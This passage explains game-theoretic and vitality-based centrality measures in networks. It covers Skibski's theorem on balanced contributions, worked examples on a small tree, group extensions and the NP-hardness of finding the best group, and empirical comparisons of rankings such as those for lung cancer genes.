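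Tarkowski and colleagues divide the measures into those based on connectivity and those based on group centralities. The connectivity measures used for communication and covert networks depend only on links inside a coalition, while group degree, closeness and betweenness also depend on links between the coalition's members and nodes outside it.

### Scoring a node by removing it

A vitality index scores a node by how much the network as a whole loses without it. If f(G) is some score for the whole network G, and G − i is the network without node i, then

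Fᵢ(G) = f(G) − f(G − i).

Degree is a vitality index in which f is the number of links. Flow betweenness is another, in which f is the total flow over all pairs of nodes. The flow between two nodes is the largest number of paths that can connect them without sharing a link. In the example tree, every pair has a flow of 1, so f is 10. Removing C leaves only the pair A–B connected, so C scores 9. B scores 7, and A, D and E score 4 each. Each score is the node's betweenness plus 4, because removing a node also removes the four pairs it belongs to.

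Every vitality index satisfies balanced contributions, here in a version that removes the node itself as well as its links. The proof only requires writing out the change in i's score when j disappears:

Fᵢ(G) − Fᵢ(G − j) = f(G) − f(G − i) − f(G − j) + f(G − i − j).

Swapping i and j leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so removing i changes j's score by the same amount as removing j changes i's. In the tree, removing C lowers A's flow betweenness from 4 to 1, and removing A lowers C's from 9 to 6. Both scores fall by 3 because three pairs (A–C, A–D and A–E) need both nodes.

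Skibski (2021), in *Vitality Indices are Equivalent to Induced Game-Theoretic Centralities*, proved the converse, that every centrality with balanced contributions is a vitality index. To see why, remove the nodes one at a time and add up the score each node has just before it goes. Balanced contributions can be rearranged as

Fᵢ(G) + Fⱼ(G − i) = Fⱼ(G) + Fᵢ(G − j),

so swapping two consecutive removals doesn't change the total. Every order therefore gives the same total, which can serve as f(G). Removing i first shows that f(G) − f(G − i) is exactly i's score.

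The Myerson value with v(S) = |S|² illustrates this. If C is removed first, its value at removal is 7.67. A is removed next with a value of 2, and the remaining three nodes have no links, so each has a value of 1. If A is removed first, its value is 3.67, C's is then 6, and the other three nodes again have 1 each. The values add up to 12.67 in both orders.

Skibski also shows that the vitality indices are exactly the induced measures based on the Shapley value. A vitality index defines a game in which a coalition's worth is the total score its members would have if they were the whole network. The scores satisfy efficiency and balanced contributions in this game, and Myerson proved in 1980 that only the Shapley value satisfies both. Conversely, the Shapley value of any induced game satisfies balanced contributions, so it must be a vitality index.

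The same scores can therefore come from a single removal or from an average over all coalitions, but the two calculations use different functions. A function too crude to distinguish nodes by removing them one at a time may still distinguish them when averaged over coalitions. One example is 2 × (number of nodes − number of connected parts), applied to a square of four nodes with one diagonal. Removing any node leaves the other three connected and lowers the function by 2, so every node scores 2. Used as the value function of a game, the same function produces attachment centrality, which gives 1.67 to the two nodes on the diagonal and 1.33 to the other two. The scores differ because the average includes smaller coalitions, among them the pair of nodes connected only by the diagonal.

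### Which classical measures qualify

Of the best-known classical measures, only degree and the version of flow betweenness above are vitality indices. Another common version of flow betweenness, which leaves out the flow to and from the node itself, is not a vitality index.

Ordinary betweenness fails in the example tree. Removing A lowers C's betweenness from 5 to 3, because C lies on the shortest paths from A to other nodes. Removing C leaves A's betweenness at 0, because A lies on no shortest path between other nodes. Skibski shows that eigenvector centrality and PageRank also fail, as does stress centrality, which counts the shortest paths through a node.

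Almost no distance-based measures are vitality indices. Distance-based measures include closeness, harmonic centrality (the sum of 1/distance to every other node) and the number of nodes within a fixed number of steps. Skibski proves that such a measure can be a vitality index only if it equals a constant times the node's degree, plus an amount that depends only on the number of nodes in the network.

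A small case shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose that a measure depends only on a node's distances and satisfies balanced contributions. Take the chain X–Y–Z and add a node H linked to all three. Deleting the link Y–Z doesn't change X's distances, because X can still reach Z in two steps through H. It doesn't change H's distances either, whether or not X is there. The deletion therefore changes neither X's score nor how much H's score would drop if X were removed. By balanced contributions, it can't change how much X's score would drop if H were removed. X's score in the original chain must then be the same with or without the link Y–Z, even though X can reach Z only through that link. So nodes more than one step away can't affect the score.

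Whether it matters that a measure fails depends on what the measure is used for. Someone who wants to know how much damage removing a node would do has good reason to use a vitality index. Choosing a site for a hospital calls instead for a measure that reflects how far people have to travel.

### Links between people of unequal standing

Balanced contributions implies fairness, which requires both ends of a link to gain equally from it, but it isn't obvious that they should. Skibski and colleagues consider this reasonable for connectivity, since a link needs both ends to hold a network together. In a social network, though, a link may be worth far more to the person of lower standing. Skibski concludes that no vitality index will suit an application for which balanced contributions is unsuitable.

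Suppose A in the example tree is a newcomer who gets to know C, the best-connected person.

| Measure | Change for A | Change for C |
|---|---|---|
| Summed distance (lower is better) | −3 | −1 |
| Degree | +1 | +1 |
| Myerson value | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Coverage game | +0.03 | +0.28 |

Closeness fits the story best, because A gets closer to C, D and E, while C gets closer only to A. In the coverage game, most of the benefit goes to C instead, because A has become easier for others to reach.

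Two people gain equally from a link between them even if they have different personal weights, as the hijackers did in the analysis by Husslage and colleagues. The argument for fairness requires only that the link not affect the value of any coalition containing just one of them. The gains can differ only if the value function counts links leaving the coalition or if a different rule of division is used, such as the Owen value, which can give the two people different gains if they belong to different communities.

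### Whether the scores should add up to a fixed total

Efficiency, which fixes the total of the scores, is necessary when players have money to divide. Ranking nodes doesn't involve dividing anything, and Skibski and colleagues see no clear reason for a centrality to meet the condition. They give the example of group betweenness, where efficiency forces the scores to add up to 0.

Cesari and colleagues, who use efficiency as one of the four conditions behind their gene score, treat it as a convention that "determines the scale of measure". But it does more than that. Their other three conditions are that:

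- two genes with the same weight and the same neighbours score the same,
- a gene without links scores its own weight,
- raising a gene's weight from zero changes its own score and each neighbour's score by the same amount.

A much simpler score, a gene's own weight plus the weights of its neighbours, also meets these three conditions. If all weights are 1, this score is the degree plus 1. Efficiency rules out this score because all the genes that can cover a given gene must share a single unit of credit. This sharing changes the ranking as well as the scale, so efficiency is the condition that separates the coverage score from degree.

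Skibski's theorem suggests a better defence. In an induced game, a coalition's worth can be read as the total score its members should have if they were the whole network. On this reading, the analyst has already set the totals by choosing the value function, so efficiency places no further demand on the scores. The total is twice the number of links for degree, and for the connectivity game it is 1 if the network is connected and 0 otherwise.

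Kucharczuk and Skibski show how much this choice matters for vitality indices that give 0 to isolated nodes and the same score to every node with exactly one link. If the total in each connected part depends only on its number of nodes, the measure must be attachment centrality, apart from a constant factor. If the total depends only on the number of links, the measure must be degree. For the square with a diagonal, attachment centrality totals 6 and degree totals 10. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on whether an extra link should raise the total.

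This defence doesn't apply to the coverage game, where the worth of {B} depends on nodes outside the coalition. Efficiency then needs a reason specific to the problem, such as a company having a budget to divide among the influencers it hired.

### Extending a score from nodes to groups

Most centralities can be extended to groups in several ways. Group closeness, for instance, can use the distance to a group's nearest member, to its farthest member or to an average one. Kucharczuk and Skibski prove that for a vitality index, exactly one extension is itself a vitality index:

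F_S(G) = f(G) − f(G − S),

where G − S is the network without the members of S. The scores of single nodes leave no room for another, because removing the members one at a time, as with the pairs of hijackers, breaks the group's score into single-node scores.

For {B, C} in the example tree, this extension of degree gives 4, the number of links that would disappear if both nodes were removed. The degrees of B and C add up to 5, and Everett and Borgatti's group degree is 3.

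Another common approach is to merge the group into a single node and score that node, but this can distort the network. Merging A and D creates a cycle, and the merged node gets a flow betweenness of 6. Merging B and C also gives 6, although these two keep the whole tree connected. The vitality extension gives 10 to {B, C} and 7 to {A, D}.

Scoring a group of k nodes takes at most k single-node calculations. But Kucharczuk and Skibski prove that finding the best group of a given size is NP-hard for every vitality index that meets two mild conditions. The function f must depend only on the shape of the network, not on the names of the nodes, and it must be higher for a network with links than for the same nodes without any. They know of no vitality index that violates either condition.

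The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether some set of k nodes includes at least one end of every link. If such a set exists, removing it leaves no links, so f takes its lowest possible value for the remaining number of nodes. The best group of k nodes must then be such a set. A program that could find the best group would therefore solve vertex cover, which is NP-hard.

In the tree, both {B, C} and {A, C} include at least one end of every link. They tie for the best pair under every vitality index that meets the two conditions, as they did under group closeness.

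For degree, greedy selection is still guaranteed to find a group with at least about 63% of the best possible score for its size, because the number of links a group touches is monotone and submodular. The guarantee doesn't apply to attachment centrality, which isn't submodular: the top pair of 9/11 hijackers scored more together than the sum of their separate scores.

### How closely the rankings agree

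Researchers often compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of node pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example tree, the coverage game and closeness agree on seven of the ten pairs, disagree on A–D and A–E, and both leave D and E tied. Tau is therefore 0.5, although the top two nodes are the same in both rankings.

*Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (Bi, Jiao and Zhou, 2025) compared 16 measures on 80 real networks and found moderate to high agreement overall. Four of the measures formed one group and seven another, with a tau above 0.7 for every pair within a group. The other five measures correlated only weakly.

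Comparisons between game-theoretic and classical scores cover far fewer networks. *Power indices of influence games and new centrality measures for social networks* (Molinero, Riquelme and Serna, 2013) used three small ones: interactions among monkeys, choices of dining partners and discussions in a student government. Its game uses a threshold model of spread with fixed instead of random thresholds, and a coalition wins if it can activate a required number of nodes. The paper scored the nodes by the Banzhaf index and the Shapley value, which is called the Shapley–Shubik index in games where every coalition either wins or loses.

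The rankings were similar to those from degree, closeness and betweenness in some cases and quite different in others, especially in the student government. Only that network's data included a threshold for each person, which the classical measures ignore, so this extra information may explain the difference. Extra information may also explain the differences in the Bali and 9/11 networks. On the student network, the classical measures also differed considerably from one another.

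Molinero and colleagues also proposed a measure called satisfaction, the share of all coalitions that either include the node and win or exclude it and lose. It always ranks the nodes in the same order as the Banzhaf index. Adding a node to a coalition never turns a win into a loss in this game, so a node's satisfaction equals ½ + d/2ⁿ, where d is the number of coalitions in which the node is decisive and n is the number of nodes. The Banzhaf index is proportional to d.

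In the lung cancer network, the coverage score had a correlation of 0.69 with degree and 0.80 with betweenness. The correlation with betweenness was even stronger for the ratings of brain areas and the router scores with equal traffic.

These correlations are high enough that an analyst who already has the betweenness scores may learn little from the Shapley value. But two measures can correlate highly over a whole network and still differ on which nodes are at the top. For the lung cancer genes, Cesari and colleagues computed Pearson correlations, which compare scores instead of ranks. The correlation with betweenness was high, but more than a third of the top 5% of genes by Shapley value were not in the top 5% by betweenness.

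The correlation with closeness was 0, yet the two rankings shared more than a third of their top genes, far more than expected by chance. A laboratory that can test only a hundred genes should therefore compare the tops of the lists directly.
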